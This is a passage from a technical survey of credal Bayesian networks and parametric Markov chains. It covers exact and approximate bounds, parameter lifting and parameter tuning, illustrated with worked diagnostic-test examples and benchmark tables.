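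At a corner, every switch is certain to be "yes" or "no", so each corner splits the list into two groups. If the "yes" group adds up to a, a token that started in state 1 survives all the steps with probability 2^(−a/z), and one that started in state 2 survives with probability 2^(−(2z−a)/z). The product of these probabilities is 1/4, so their sum is smallest when both are 1/2, which requires a = z. The upper probability of the trap is therefore exactly 2/3 if the list has an equal split, and lower if it doesn't.

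The list 3, 2, 1 splits evenly into 3 and 2 + 1, and the upper probability is 2/3, or 0.667. The list 3, 1, 1 can't be split evenly. The best split is 3 against 1 + 1, and the upper probability is 0.663. An algorithm that computed upper probabilities quickly would therefore also solve the splitting problem quickly.

The proof relies on very small differences between the two cases. With ten-digit numbers, they may differ only beyond the twentieth decimal place, which is more precision than a diagnosis needs. So the proof shows that the exact bound is hard to compute, but it doesn't rule out a good approximation. But de Campos and Cozman showed that if variables can have any number of values, even approximating the bounds with a guaranteed error is NP-hard on polytrees.

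### Other meanings of independence, and shared parameters

Computing exact bounds in tree-shaped networks is hard under the strong extension but easy under the epistemic extension. The strong extension requires a table row to have the same entries wherever the calculation uses it. Epistemic irrelevance lets the row's entries vary with the variable's non-descendants other than its parents, so an algorithm can choose them separately for each use.

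This freedom can widen the bounds. In an example from Mauá and colleagues, a hidden Markov model has two states with one reading each, and only the table for the second reading is imprecise. The lower probability of the first reading given the second is 4/7 (0.571) under the strong extension. It drops to 13/28 (0.464) under the epistemic extension, where the second reading's table may vary with the first reading. Since the epistemic extension contains the strong one, a modeller who believes in strong independence can still use the fast algorithm for epistemic trees, and the resulting range is guaranteed to contain the range under the strong extension.

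Mauá and colleagues prove that the two extensions give the same bounds for naive Bayes networks. The two-test network is a naive Bayes network, so its range of 0.052 to 0.414 holds under both.

All these results assume that the rows are separately specified. If one parameter appears in several tables, the value that gives the bound may lie inside the parameter's range, so checking only the corners is not enough. For parametric Markov chains, the corresponding problem is to decide whether some parameter values bring the probability of reaching a given state to a required level. This problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains all of NP and may be larger. This complexity is measured in the size of the chain, which can be exponentially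 larger than the Bayesian network it came from.

### Inner bounds

Every network in the credal set gives an answer between the lower and upper probabilities, so the smallest and largest answers found so far form an inner range, which lies within the true range. An inner range can understate the uncertainty, which is dangerous if somebody uses it to show that a decision is safe.

The simplest method is to sample networks at random. Twenty random corners of the two-test network have a 72 percent chance of including the one that gives the highest answer. With thirty uncertain yes-or-no rows and a single best corner, each draw has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it.

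Local search does better by changing one credal set at a time. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* describes a version that fixes all the sets but one at their current corners, picks the best corner for that one, and repeats this for each set until no change raises the probability. The search always ends, because every change raises the probability and there are finitely many corners. It may miss the best combination, but it found the exact upper probability in most of the paper's medium-sized test networks. It has no settings to tune, unlike the simulated annealing and genetic algorithms that researchers had tried before.

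If the credal sets are given as linear constraints, linear programming can replace the search through corners. When all tables but one are fixed, the answer is a ratio of two linear functions of that table's entries, and the Charnes–Cooper transformation turns the problem of optimizing this ratio into an ordinary linear program. ApproxLP, a method from 2015, solves a sequence of these programs.

### Outer bounds from intervals

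An outer range is guaranteed to contain the true one. It errs on the side of caution, but it can be too wide to be useful. In the two-test network, with one positive and one negative result, the probability of infection together with this evidence lies between 0.007 and 0.027. The probability of the evidence lies between 0.04525 and 0.15525. Bounding the two separately and dividing gives

0.007 / 0.15525 = 0.045 and 0.027 / 0.04525 = 0.597

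The exact range is 0.052 to 0.414. The outer range includes probabilities above one half, so a doctor might think infection could be more likely than not, although no permitted network gives that answer. The outer range is too wide because its numerator and denominator use inconsistent values. For the upper bound, infected patients contribute 0.027 to the numerator but only 0.007 to the denominator.

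Keeping "infected" and "not infected" separate solves the problem here. The joint probability of "not infected" and the evidence is between 0.03825 and 0.12825, so the exact upper bound is 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.03825) = 0.414.

Tessem's A/R algorithm, from 1992, applies a similar correction as it passes intervals between the variables of a polytree. A/R stands for annihilation and reinforcement, two operations that tighten intervals using the fact that probabilities sum to one. The algorithm handles variables with any number of values, but it replaces each credal set with a separate probability interval for each value, which discards any relation between the probabilities.

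*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* improves on this with A/R+. Each time the algorithm combines messages, it turns the intervals back into credal sets, does the local calculation exactly, and then reduces the result to intervals. In a test on one polytree of three-valued variables, with random credal sets of two corners each, the average relative error of an upper probability fell from 38 percent to 3 percent. The ranges for another variable in the same polytree narrowed much less, from an average width of 0.47 to 0.39.

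Tighter outer bounds also speed up branch and bound. With three corners per set, the polytree had 3²¹ combinations, or about 10 billion. The search examined an average of 254,559 search-tree nodes with A/R and 7,271 with A/R+, and the average time fell from 395 seconds to 17.

### Relaxing a circuit

Interval propagation in this form requires a polytree. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) presents an outer bound for graphs of any shape. The method first compiles the network into a circuit, a diagram of sums and products that computes probabilities. The circuit handles the variables in a fixed order, parents before children. Each sum belongs to one variable and weights its branches by a row of that variable's table.

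The same row can appear at many sums. In the credal network, all its copies must have the same entries, which makes the maximum hard to find. The relaxation drops this requirement, so an algorithm can choose the best permitted row at each sum in a single pass from the bottom of the circuit to the top, in time proportional to the circuit's size. The relaxation still allows every network in the credal set, so the result is never below the true maximum.

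Wijk and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that has a severe strain, which at most 10 percent of patients have. A patient with the severe strain tests positive with probability 0.5 and has symptoms with a probability v between 0.4 and 0.8. The rule is to treat a patient who has both a positive test and symptoms, or neither. They want to bound the probability that a patient has the severe strain and gets no treatment.

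If the circuit handles the test before the symptoms, there are two copies of v. After a positive test, the rule denies treatment to patients without symptoms, and the worst case is v = 0.4. After a negative test, it denies treatment to patients with symptoms, and the worst case is v = 0.8. The bound is

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07

In any actual network, v has only one value, and the probability is 0.1 × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.05 whatever that value is.

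Wijk and colleagues prove that the bound equals the true maximum for a larger network in which every variable has extra arrows from all the variables before it in the order, so its rows may vary with all of them. The bound is therefore tight if this extra freedom doesn't raise the maximum. Whether it does can depend on the order. If the circuit in the example handles symptoms before the test, there is only one copy of v, the test's table is exact, and the bound is 0.05.

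The method bounds the unconditional probability of an event. For a conditional query, the modeller can bound the probability that the event and the evidence both occur, and the probability that the evidence occurs but the event does not, then combine the two as in the two-test network.

To get an inner bound as well, Wijk and colleagues take the relaxed solution, keep one copy of each row, and improve the result by local search. They tested both bounds on CREPO, the repository of small and moderate-sized credal networks. Exact elimination solved 768 of the 960 queries and ran out of memory on the other 192. The table gives average errors in the upper probability, measured against the best outer bound for the 192 harder queries because their exact answers were unknown.

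| Method | Kind of bound | Error, 768 queries | Time, including compilation | Difference, 192 harder queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact elimination | exact | 0 | 626 ms | out of memory |
| ApproxLP | inner | −0.052 | 384 ms | −0.053 |
| Relaxed solution plus local search | inner | −0.043 | 52 ms | −0.074 |
| Circuit relaxation, one order | outer | +0.0018 | 8 ms | +0.022 |
| Circuit relaxation, best of 30 orders | outer | +0.0015 | 827 ms | 0 |

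On networks small enough to solve exactly, the outer bound is on average much closer to the exact answer than either inner bound. Trying 30 orders hardly helped on these networks and took longer than exact elimination. On the harder queries, it lowered the bound by 0.022, to within 0.053 of the exact answer on average.

In another test, on a network with 70 variables, exact elimination and ApproxLP both ran out of memory. The circuit took 287 seconds to compile, and the outer bound then took 4 seconds to compute. Compilation is the method's main weakness because the circuit can be exponentially large.

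### Belief functions on chains

Belief functions, from the work of Dempster and Shafer, are another way to get outer bounds. A belief function is defined by spreading a total mass of one over sets of values instead of single values. Mass on the set {red, green} means the color is red or green, with no information about which.

*Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) tests this method on chains, where each variable depends only on the one before it. Exact bounds on chains are easy to compute, so they can be used to measure how much precision the method loses. In one example, a ball is drawn from an urn with four colors in uncertain proportions, and then a coin that depends on the ball's color is flipped. The red coin lands heads with probability at least 0.8 and the green coin with probability at least 0.6, so if the ball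 is red or green, the probability of heads is at least 0.6. Dempster's rule for combining belief functions gives only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because it treats the two rows as independent sources and multiplies their bounds. For the whole urn, the exact lower probability of heads is 0.328. The basic method gives 0.253, and a more elaborate one, which solves a linear program to find the best masses, gives 0.286.

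Several assignments of mass can fit the same ranges, and some of them don't give outer bounds. In another example, four values each have a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower probabilities of an event in the four corresponding rows are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. One assignment that fits these ranges gives the event a lower bound of 0.54, which is above the true lower probability of 0.52. Sangalli and colleagues prove that a particular assignment, which they call the standard good mass, always gives outer bounds. It exists only if the ranges meet a numerical condition, and if they don't, the method widens them first. For k variables with n values each, the number of steps grows in proportion to kn³.

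After one step of a chain with random ranges, the basic method's ranges were on average 19 percent wider than the exact ones for yes-or-no variables and 60 percent wider for variables with eight values. The more elaborate version reduced the excess for eight-valued variables to 32 percent. The excess grew along the chain, and with five values per variable, the ranges ended up twice as wide as the exact ones.

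Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the method is often too imprecise to be practical, although they see some promise in using it on yes-or-no variables and in the elaborate version. Their results give little reason to try the basic method on larger variables in more complex graphs.

### No guarantee, or a chosen error

Some methods give neither kind of bound. Loopy 2U passes 2U's messages around a graph with loops until they settle. Such a graph can come from converting variables with more than two values into yes-or-no variables. Loops allow inconsistent choices of corners, which tend to widen the result, and they can cause the same evidence to be counted twice, which can shift the result in either direction. The output may be close to the true range, but we can't use it to guarantee that an answer is safe.

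An approximation scheme gives the strongest guarantee. The modeller chooses an error ε, and the scheme finds an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the true bound. The 2011 paper that introduced credal variable elimination is named after such a scheme. If both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded, the scheme runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Mauá and colleagues describe this as the only known positive result on approximation for networks whose exact bounds are NP-hard to compute.

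The exact algorithm has to keep every candidate pair that no other pair dominates, and there may be exponentially many. The approximation scheme shortens these lists by treating pairs as equal if their numbers differ only by a small factor, such as 1.01, and keeping one from each group. There are about 700 steps of that size between 0.001 and 1, so a list of pairs of single numbers in that range needs at most about 490,000 entries, however many combinations of corners the network has. The errors multiply as the algorithm multiplies tables, so a larger network needs smaller steps.

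The scheme needs both restrictions because they limit the size of the tables. Two four-entry tables contain eight numbers in total, which raises the limit on the list's length to 700⁸, or about 6 × 10²². The time is still polynomial because the exponent is fixed, but a limit this large is not useful in practice.

The scheme's answer comes from an actual choice of corners, so it is also an inner bound. For an upper probability, multiplying that answer by 1 + ε gives an outer bound.

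### Imprecise probabilistic programs

A modeller can also write a credal model as a program. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) present IMP, a small language for this, in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*. IMP programs use ordinary coin flips with known probabilities and "Knightian" flips, whose probability may be anything from 0 to 1. A Knightian flip that chooses between a coin with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.9 represents a range such as the one for s.

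IMP compiles a program into a binary decision diagram, a compact form of a logical formula. The same diagram then supports three calculations:

| Calculation | Result | Cost with k Knightian flips |
|---|---|---|
| Try every flip at 0 and 1 | exact bounds | 2ᵏ passes |
| Follow the gradient | inner bound | one pass per step |
| Use intervals as weights | outer bound | one pass |

The exact calculation enumerates corners and discards any where the evidence has probability zero, as in regular conditioning. Liell-Cock and Staton apply it to a family with two children, one human and one alien. The human child is a boy with probability 1/2, nothing is known about the alien child's sex, and the evidence is that at least one child is a boy. The probability that both are boys then ranges from 0 to 1/2.

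The gradient method can stop at a combination that isn't the best. Liell-Cock and Staton report that, on a family of urn problems, the method stays accurate for up to nine colors. Nine colors require seven Knightian flips, so the exact method needs only 128 passes.

The paper's robot example seems to contain an error. The robot crosses a road in two moves, scoring 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for staying at the start. Each move takes it forward with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and if it doesn't move forward, it moves back with a probability of at most 0.2. The paper gives 4.5 as the lowest expected score, with forward probabilities of 0.8 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. By the paper's own definitions, these probabilities give −1. Using 0.5 for both moves gives −2.5, which is the true minimum.

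The interval calculation is sound but can be extremely loose. It gives each outcome of a Knightian flip a weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the weights to add up to one. For a test that detects between 70 and 90 percent of infections, these rules give a detection probability between 0 and 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, which excludes no possible value. The calculation also treats each outcome of the program separately, so the same flip can have different probabilities in different outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes with scores of 10 and −10 always have equal probability, so the expected score is 0, but the interval method gives a range from −5 to 5.

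Each Knightian flip has a name, and two flips on different branches of a program can share a name and therefore a probability. The language rejects a program that repeats a name on the same path, because the name could mean either one flip used twice or two flips with the same unknown probability. The two-test network with a single detection rate s for both tests needs the second meaning, so a programmer has to give the tests separate names. IMP's exact bounds are then 0.052 and 0.414, the same as for two unrelated tests.

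## Parameters shared between tables

The bounds of 0.052 and 0.414 for the two-test network allow the first test to detect 90 percent of infections and the second only 70 percent. Two tests from the same kit have a single detection rate, s, and a single false-positive rate, f. The probability of infection after one positive and one negative result is then

0.1s(1 − s) / (0.1s(1 − s) + 0.9f(1 − f))

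With s between 0.7 and 0.9 and f between 0.05 and 0.15, this probability ranges from 0.073 to 0.329. That is almost 30 percent narrower than the range for separate rows.

The probability of infection is highest at s = 0.7 and f = 0.05, where the kit misses as many infections as the range allows. This is because a low detection rate affects both results. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.7, an infected patient is 22 percent less likely to get the positive result but three times as likely to get the negative one.

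Sharing narrows the range here because s has opposite effects in the two tables. If both tests are positive, a higher s makes infection more likely in both tables, so the range is 0.708 to 0.973 whether or not the tests share their parameters.

Partial sharing gives a range in between. If the tests come from different batches, so that each detection rate can differ from s by up to 0.02 but f is the same for both, the range after one positive and one negative result is 0.058 to 0.350.

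### A maximum inside the range

With a shared s, checking only the corners is no longer enough, because s(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5. If s ranges from 0.4 to 0.9, the highest probability of infection is 0.369, at s = 0.5 and f = 0.05, while the highest value at any corner is 0.360.

The error can be much larger. If s ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the true maximum is 0.369, but neither endpoint gives more than 0.174. An analyst who checked only the corners would mistake an inner bound for the exact one.

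Gaps in a shared parameter's range can also affect the probability bounds, although they make no difference when the rows are separate. If s can only be 0.4 or 0.9, the upper probability is 0.360, but allowing every value in between raises it to 0.369.

### From a network to a Markov chain

The two-test formula is short enough to analyze by hand. Salmani and Katoen translate larger networks into parametric Markov chains, where the query's probability is the probability of reaching a particular state.

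The chain assigns values to the variables one at a time, parents first, and drops each value once no remaining table depends on it.

Evidence requires two changes. The chain has to know whether the query is true when it reaches the last observed variable, so it keeps the values of unobserved variables until then. And whenever an observed variable gets a value that contradicts the evidence, the run goes back to the start and tries again. For the two-test network with a positive and then a negative result, the chain has seven states:

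| Current state | Next state | Probability | Probability of returning to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Infected | 0.1 | – |
| Start | Not infected | 0.9 | – |
| Infected | Infected, first test positive | s | 1 − s |
| Infected, first test positive | End: infected | 1 − s | s |
| Not infected | Not infected, first test positive | f | 1 − f |
| Not infected, first test positive | End: not infected | 1 − f | f |

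At s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a single attempt ends in "infected" with probability 0.016 and in "not infected" with probability 0.081. With the remaining probability of 0.903, the chain returns to the start. It needs about ten attempts on average. The probability that it finally ends in "infected" is 0.016 / 0.097 = 0.165, because restarting has the same effect as dividing by the probability of the evidence.

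Salmani and Katoen also describe a version without restarts, which divides the probability of the query and evidence together by the probability of the evidence. The version with restarts has only one probability to bound, so it avoids the overly wide ranges that come from bounding the numerator and denominator separately.

The chain can be much smaller than the joint distribution. With twenty tests instead of two, the chain would have 43 states, while the joint distribution would have about two million entries. But in some networks the chain must keep many values at once, and then the number of states can grow exponentially.

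### Computing the formula

State elimination computes the query's formula from the chain by removing the intermediate states one at a time. In the two-test chain, an infected patient reaches the end state in two steps, with probability s(1 − s). The method replaces these steps with one direct transition with the same probability. All other paths from the "infected" state lead back to the start.

After the same replacements for uninfected patients, three transitions leave the start. One leads to "infected" with probability 0.1s(1 − s), and another to "not infected" with probability 0.9f(1 − f). The third loops back to the start with the remaining probability, r. The method deletes the loop and divides the other two probabilities by 1 − r, which gives the formula at the beginning of this section.

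The order of elimination doesn't affect the result, but it strongly affects the amount of computation. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs choose one by rules of thumb.

The formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a chain that reaches its target only if n steps all succeed, where step i fails with probability xᵢ. The probability of success is

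(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

This product is short, but multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ terms, more than a million for n = 20. In general, the formula is one sum over many paths divided by another, and there may be no short way to write it. If the number of parameters is fixed, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of states.

Medium-sized formulas are still practical. In 2021 Salmani and Katoen computed formulas with up to 380 parameters using Storm, a program for analyzing probabilistic models. The table gives some results from their longer 2023 article. The degree is the largest number of parameters multiplied together in any term.

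| Network | Variables | Parameters | Degree | Terms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hailfinder | 56 | 380 | 3 | 9,943 | 33 seconds |
| water | 32 | 255 | 9 | 273,011 | 247 seconds |
| win95pts | 76 | 200 | 16 | 7,529,772 | 437 seconds |
| alarm | 37 | 85 | 10 | 651,937 | 201 seconds |
| child | 20 | 60 | 13 | 6,529,728 | 269 seconds |

The difficulty depends more on how many tables contain parameters than on how many parameters there are, because each term can include at most one entry from each table. The child network has less than a sixth as many parameters as hailfinder, but its formula is more than 600 times as long. The 380 parameters of hailfinder are in only three tables, while the 200 parameters of win95pts are spread over 22.

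In the 2021 tests, each parameter occurred in only one row, so none were shared. This hardly matters for computing formulas, because replacing s₁ and s₂ with a single s can merge terms in a multiplied-out formula but never adds any.

Sharing matters more when the analyst looks for the formula's largest and smallest values, because these may no longer be at corners. Jansen and colleagues say that exact solvers for such problems can handle only a few parameters.

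### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting, a method from 2016, takes a box, which is a range for each parameter, and computes an outer range for the query's probability without needing the formula.

The method first treats each occurrence of a parameter as a separate unknown. In the two-test chain, the two tests can then have different detection rates and different false-positive rates. Each unknown now affects only one state, so its best value is at one end of its range, and the method keeps only the two ends.

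The result is a Markov decision process, a chain in which some states have several sets of transition probabilities to choose from. Here, four states have two sets each. Standard algorithms find the choices that make reaching the target state most likely and least likely.

The highest probability of infection comes from choosing 0.9 and then 0.7 for s, and 0.05 and then 0.15 for f. The lowest comes from the opposite choices. The lifted range is therefore 0.052 to 0.414, the same as for separate rows. In some networks the lifted range is wider than the range for separate rows, because several states of the chain can use the same row and lifting gives each of them its own copy. The circuit relaxation in the previous section has the same weakness.

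The remedy is to split the box. If s can only be between 0.7 and 0.8, its two copies can differ by at most 0.1. Halving both ranges gives four boxes:

| Range of s | Range of f | Lifted range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.141 to 0.372 | 0.165 to 0.329 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.103 to 0.239 | 0.122 to 0.206 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.086 to 0.308 | 0.100 to 0.272 |
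| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.062 to 0.190 | 0.073 to 0.165 |

Together, the boxes contain every permitted pair of s and f, so the new outer range is 0.062 to 0.372. This equals the earlier range from varying only s₂ and f₁, because s₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.1 at both extremes in both calculations.

Halving both ranges again gives sixteen boxes and a range of 0.067 to 0.351. Each round cuts the excess at the upper end roughly in half, from 0.084 to 0.043 to 0.021, but quadruples the number of boxes. With ten parameters, each round would multiply the number of boxes by 1,024.

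### Splitting only the undecided boxes

The number of boxes grows more slowly if the analyst only wants to know where the answer meets a requirement. Suppose a doctor asks which values of s and f keep the probability of infection at or below 0.25 after these two test results. The lifted ranges show that the requirement holds throughout the two boxes where f is at least 0.10. Only the other two boxes, which are still undecided, need another split.

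Dividing each of them into four settles half of the new boxes. Three quarters of the original box is then settled, and the requirement holds throughout that part. Another round of division produces the first box in which every point violates the requirement, with s between 0.7 and 0.725 and f between 0.05 and 0.0625. The lifted range for that box starts at 0.265.

If lifting confirms that a box meets the requirement, that result is correct. However, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) explain in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* that lifting may fail to confirm a box that meets the requirement until the box is split. The border between good and bad values is usually curved, so no finite number of boxes can follow it exactly. The user therefore chooses a coverage, such as 99 percent, and the method stops once it has classified that share of the original box as good or bad.

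Programs often calculate the answer at a few sample points first. A box that contains both good and bad samples can't be classified as entirely good or entirely bad, so lifting it before splitting it is pointless.

### Partitioning the alarm network

Salmani and Katoen tested this method in 2021 on alarm, a network for monitoring patients. In one experiment, two parameters occurred in 26 rows of three tables, and they required the probability of a certain ventilation reading, given another reading, to be above 0.6. The method determined whether the requirement was met for 99 percent of the parameter values. The border between the values that met it and those that failed was not a simple rectangle.

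This did test shared parameters, but the sharing was artificial. Entries could share a parameter only if they had the same value in the original network, and equal values don't mean that the entries have a common cause, as the entries for two tests from the same kit do.

Further experiments on the same network show how much the number of parameters matters:

| Uncertain rows | Parameters | Share settled | Boxes | Time |
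|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 6,931 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | 99% | 10,920,661 | 294 seconds |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 5,906,311 | 107 seconds |
| 8 | 1 | 99.9999% | 21 | 0.04 seconds |
| 12 | 12 | 10% | 3,902,536 | 61 seconds |

The task is far easier when eight uncertain rows share one parameter than when each has its own, because there is only one range to split.

A model with few parameters can still take a long time to analyse. Jansen and colleagues describe a one-parameter model of a distributed protocol with 33 states and 276 transitions. Lifting settled 64 percent of the parameter's range within milliseconds, but only about 2 percent more in the rest of an hour. An exact solver covered at least 99 percent of the range within 15 seconds. Lifting works best when the copies of a parameter have little effect on each other's best values. An exact solver can be the better choice for a small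 model in which the copies conflict.

The last few percent can also take much longer to settle. On the win95pts network with eight parameters, Storm settled half of the box in 0.4 seconds and 64 percent in 71 seconds, but needed 781 seconds to reach 65 percent. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit of the method at about 15 parameters unless sharing has only a minor influence. *Finding an Ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Salmani and Katoen, 2023) uses similar box checks to find small parameter changes that make a network meet a requirement, with up to eight parameters.

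### Searching for a single set of values

A feasibility check looks for one set of values that meets a requirement, which takes much less work than determining whether the requirement holds throughout a box. The values it finds prove that an answer is possible, while lifting can prove that no permitted values give a certain answer, so the two methods complement each other as inner and outer bounds do.

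In 2021, Salmani and Katoen ran feasibility checks with up to 853 parameters, again with each parameter in only one row. They compared three search methods in 2023:

- particle swarm optimization, which tries many sets of values and moves toward the promising ones
- convex programming, which replaces the problem near the current guess with a simpler one, solves that, and repeats
- gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters in the direction that improves the answer fastest

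On hailfinder with 853 parameters, convex programming took 84 seconds and gradient descent took 186. The particle swarm found no solution within the 15-minute limit. Gradient descent was usually the fastest on smaller problems, but it has to compute a derivative for every parameter, which slows it down when there are several hundred.

These tests were somewhat favorable to the search methods. To set each requirement, Salmani and Katoen used gradient descent to find a low value of the answer and then allowed 10 percent more, so gradient descent had already found parameter values that met it. If a search fails on a real problem, the analyst doesn't know whether suitable values exist.

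### Generalized parameter lifting

Splitting is a slow way to correct for separate copies of a parameter. In *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) merge many of the copies before lifting begins. Their "big-step" transformation combines successive transitions that have the same parameter into a single transition.

In the two-test chain, s followed by 1 − s becomes one transition with probability s(1 − s), and f followed by 1 − f becomes one with probability f(1 − f). These are the same shortcuts as in state elimination, but each one contains only a single parameter, which keeps the formulas manageable. When s lies between 0.7 and 0.9, s(1 − s) lies between 0.09 and 0.21. When f lies between 0.05 and 0.15, f(1 − f) lies between 0.0475 and 0.1275. Lifting the merged chain then gives

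0.009 / (0.009 + 0.11475) = 0.073 and 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.04275) = 0.329

This is the exact range, from a single box.

Ordinary lifting requires each transition probability to be highest and lowest at the ends of the parameters' ranges, so it can't always be used on a merged chain. Heck and colleagues therefore replace each formula with the interval of values it takes within the box and solve the resulting interval chain. If s lies between 0.4 and 0.9, the interval for s(1 − s) is 0.09 to 0.25, and this gives the correct upper bound on the probability of infection, 0.369.

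The transformation can also move a choice ahead of a chance event. In an example from the paper, a commuter takes the bike with probability p and otherwise takes the bus, which is late 60 percent of the time. Whether the bike is on time depends on the wind. If the wind comes first in the chain, p occurs in two states, and lifting allows the case where the commuter takes the bike only when the wind is unfavorable, so the lower bound on the probability of arriving on time is 0.2. If the choice of vehicle comes first, p occurs only once, and the lower bound is 0.4, which is exact.

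However, the transformation never reorders different parameters along a path, because reordering can widen the range. If a step with a different parameter came between the two tests, the two uses of s would remain separate. A modeller can sometimes avoid this by processing variables that share a parameter one after the other.

The interval chains also remove other restrictions. Ordinary lifting doesn't allow a box where a transition is possible for some values and impossible for others, such as a range for f that starts at 0. It also handles many parameters in one row poorly, because it lists every combination of their lower and upper bounds. In a test on a distribution with 23 possible outcomes, ordinary lifting took 126 seconds, and with 24 it ran out of memory. Generalized lifting took less than a second even with 32.

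Parameters can now also be restricted to whole numbers, for example to switch parts of a model on or off. Heck and colleagues tested this on a power-management system with 16 on-off choices and two unknown probabilities. Generalized lifting checked all 65,536 combinations together in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 699 seconds.

The big-step transformation produced the largest gains in the experiments. On a benchmark called nrp, generalized lifting with the transformation handled 100 parameters in two seconds using one box, but without it failed to finish within an hour for five parameters. The transformation never increased the number of boxes, though it sometimes took more time than it saved. Without the transformation, generalized lifting took on average 1.46 times as long as ordinary lifting on problems that both could handle.

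Most of these benchmarks were protocols, circuits and planning problems, and only the alarm model came from a Bayesian network. The gains for other Bayesian networks will depend on how often the same parameter occurs in successive steps of the chain.

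## Changing entries to meet a requirement

Parameter lifting shows where in a box of values an answer meets a requirement. Often a modeller needs only one set of new entries that meets the requirement, preferably close to the old ones. Finding such entries is called parameter tuning.

### What a requirement can look like

Salmani and Katoen list three kinds of requirement:

- a threshold: the probability of the query is at least, or at most, a given number
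- a difference: the probability of one event exceeds that of another by at least a given amount
- a ratio: one event is at least a given number of times as likely as another

Suppose a clinic sends a patient home after one positive and one negative result only if the probability of infection is at most 0.10. In the two-test network, that probability is 0.165. Because the probabilities of "not infected" and "infected" sum to 1, the clinic could equivalently require the first to exceed the second by at least 0.80, or to be at least 9 times as large. The current difference is 0.67, and the current ratio is about 5.1.

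The three kinds are no longer equivalent when the events are not opposites. In the cow example, Salmani and Katoen require that, if the cow is pregnant, two positive tests be at least nine times as likely as two negative ones. The ratio is 4.8 with the original tests. It rises to 9.3 if the urine test misses 30 percent of pregnancies instead of 36, and the blood test misses 20 percent instead of 27.

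Minimal-change tuning also requires the new entries to be as close as possible to the old ones. Kwisthout and van der Gaag distinguish two meanings of "close". The Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, depends only on the entries that change and is easy to compute. Other measures, such as the Chan–Darwiche distance, compare the joint distributions before and after the change and are generally hard to compute.

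### Solving for one entry

When only one entry changes, the numerator and denominator of the answer are linear in it, so Chan and Darwiche can solve for the change directly. If s₂ changes by δ, the requirement becomes

0.016 − 0.08δ ≤ 0.10 × (0.097 − 0.08δ)

which gives δ ≥ 0.0875. The second test must therefore detect at least 88.75 percent of infections.

The solution is always a minimum increase or a minimum decrease in the entry. If that change would take the entry above 1 or below 0, no change to it can meet the requirement. Three runs of a standard inference algorithm are enough to find the required change for every entry in a network.

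The next table does this for the two-test network, with the probability of infection also adjustable. As a side effect, the change alters the probability of infection after two positive results, which was 0.877 before. The last column gives the new value.

| Entry changed | Current value | Value needed | Factor by which the entry's odds change | Infected, given two positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
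| Probability of infection | 0.10 | at most 0.0588 | 1.78 | 0.80 |
| f₁ | 0.10 | at least 0.178 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| s₂ | 0.80 | at least 0.8875 | 1.97 | 0.89 |
| s₁ | 0.80 | at most 0.45 | 4.89 | 0.80 |
| f₂ | 0.10 | impossible | – | – |

The smallest change, both in absolute terms and in odds, is to lower the probability of infection. The next smallest is to raise the first test's false-positive rate.

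If both tests come from the same kit, the requirement is s(1 − s) ≤ 0.09, so the shared detection rate s must be either at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The solution is no longer a single interval. At s = 0.1, infected and uninfected patients test positive equally often, so the results carry no information and the probability of infection stays at 0.10.

### Solving for a whole table

A better test usually has different detection and false-positive rates, so it makes sense to change both rows of its table. Chan and Darwiche show that this takes little extra computation, because the requirement is still linear in all of the table's entries together. With two entries, the solutions are the points on one side of a straight line.

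To pick one solution, they minimize the Chan–Darwiche distance. For a table of a yes-or-no variable, this distance is the largest change in log-odds among its rows. If one row has moved further than another, the modeller can reduce the distance and still meet the requirement by moving that row back a little and the other further. The best solution therefore shifts every row that affects the requirement by the same amount in log-odds, each in the direction that helps meet it. A simple numerical search finds the amount.

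The cow example shows the difference. The farmer wants the probability of pregnancy after two negative tests to fall from about 0.45 to at most 0.2. Let p and q be the shares of pregnancies that the urine test and the blood test miss. The odds of pregnancy are

0.87pq / (0.13 × 0.893 × 0.894)

where 0.893 and 0.894 are the probabilities that a cow that isn't pregnant tests negative. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1/4, so pq must fall from 0.0972 to 0.0298. (The longer 2023 article by Salmani and Katoen prints the limit as 0.027, which is stricter than its own formula requires.)

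SamIam, a program from Darwiche's group, computes both kinds of solution. Salmani and Katoen report the miss rates in its solutions. The false-positive rates in the whole-table solutions follow from the equal shift in log-odds.

| Change | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Largest factor by which an entry's odds change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test, one entry | 0.36 to 0.110 | stays at 0.107 | 4.5 |
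| Urine test, whole table | 0.36 to 0.120 | 0.107 to 0.028 | 4.1 |
| Blood test, one entry | 0.27 to 0.083 | stays at 0.106 | 4.1 |
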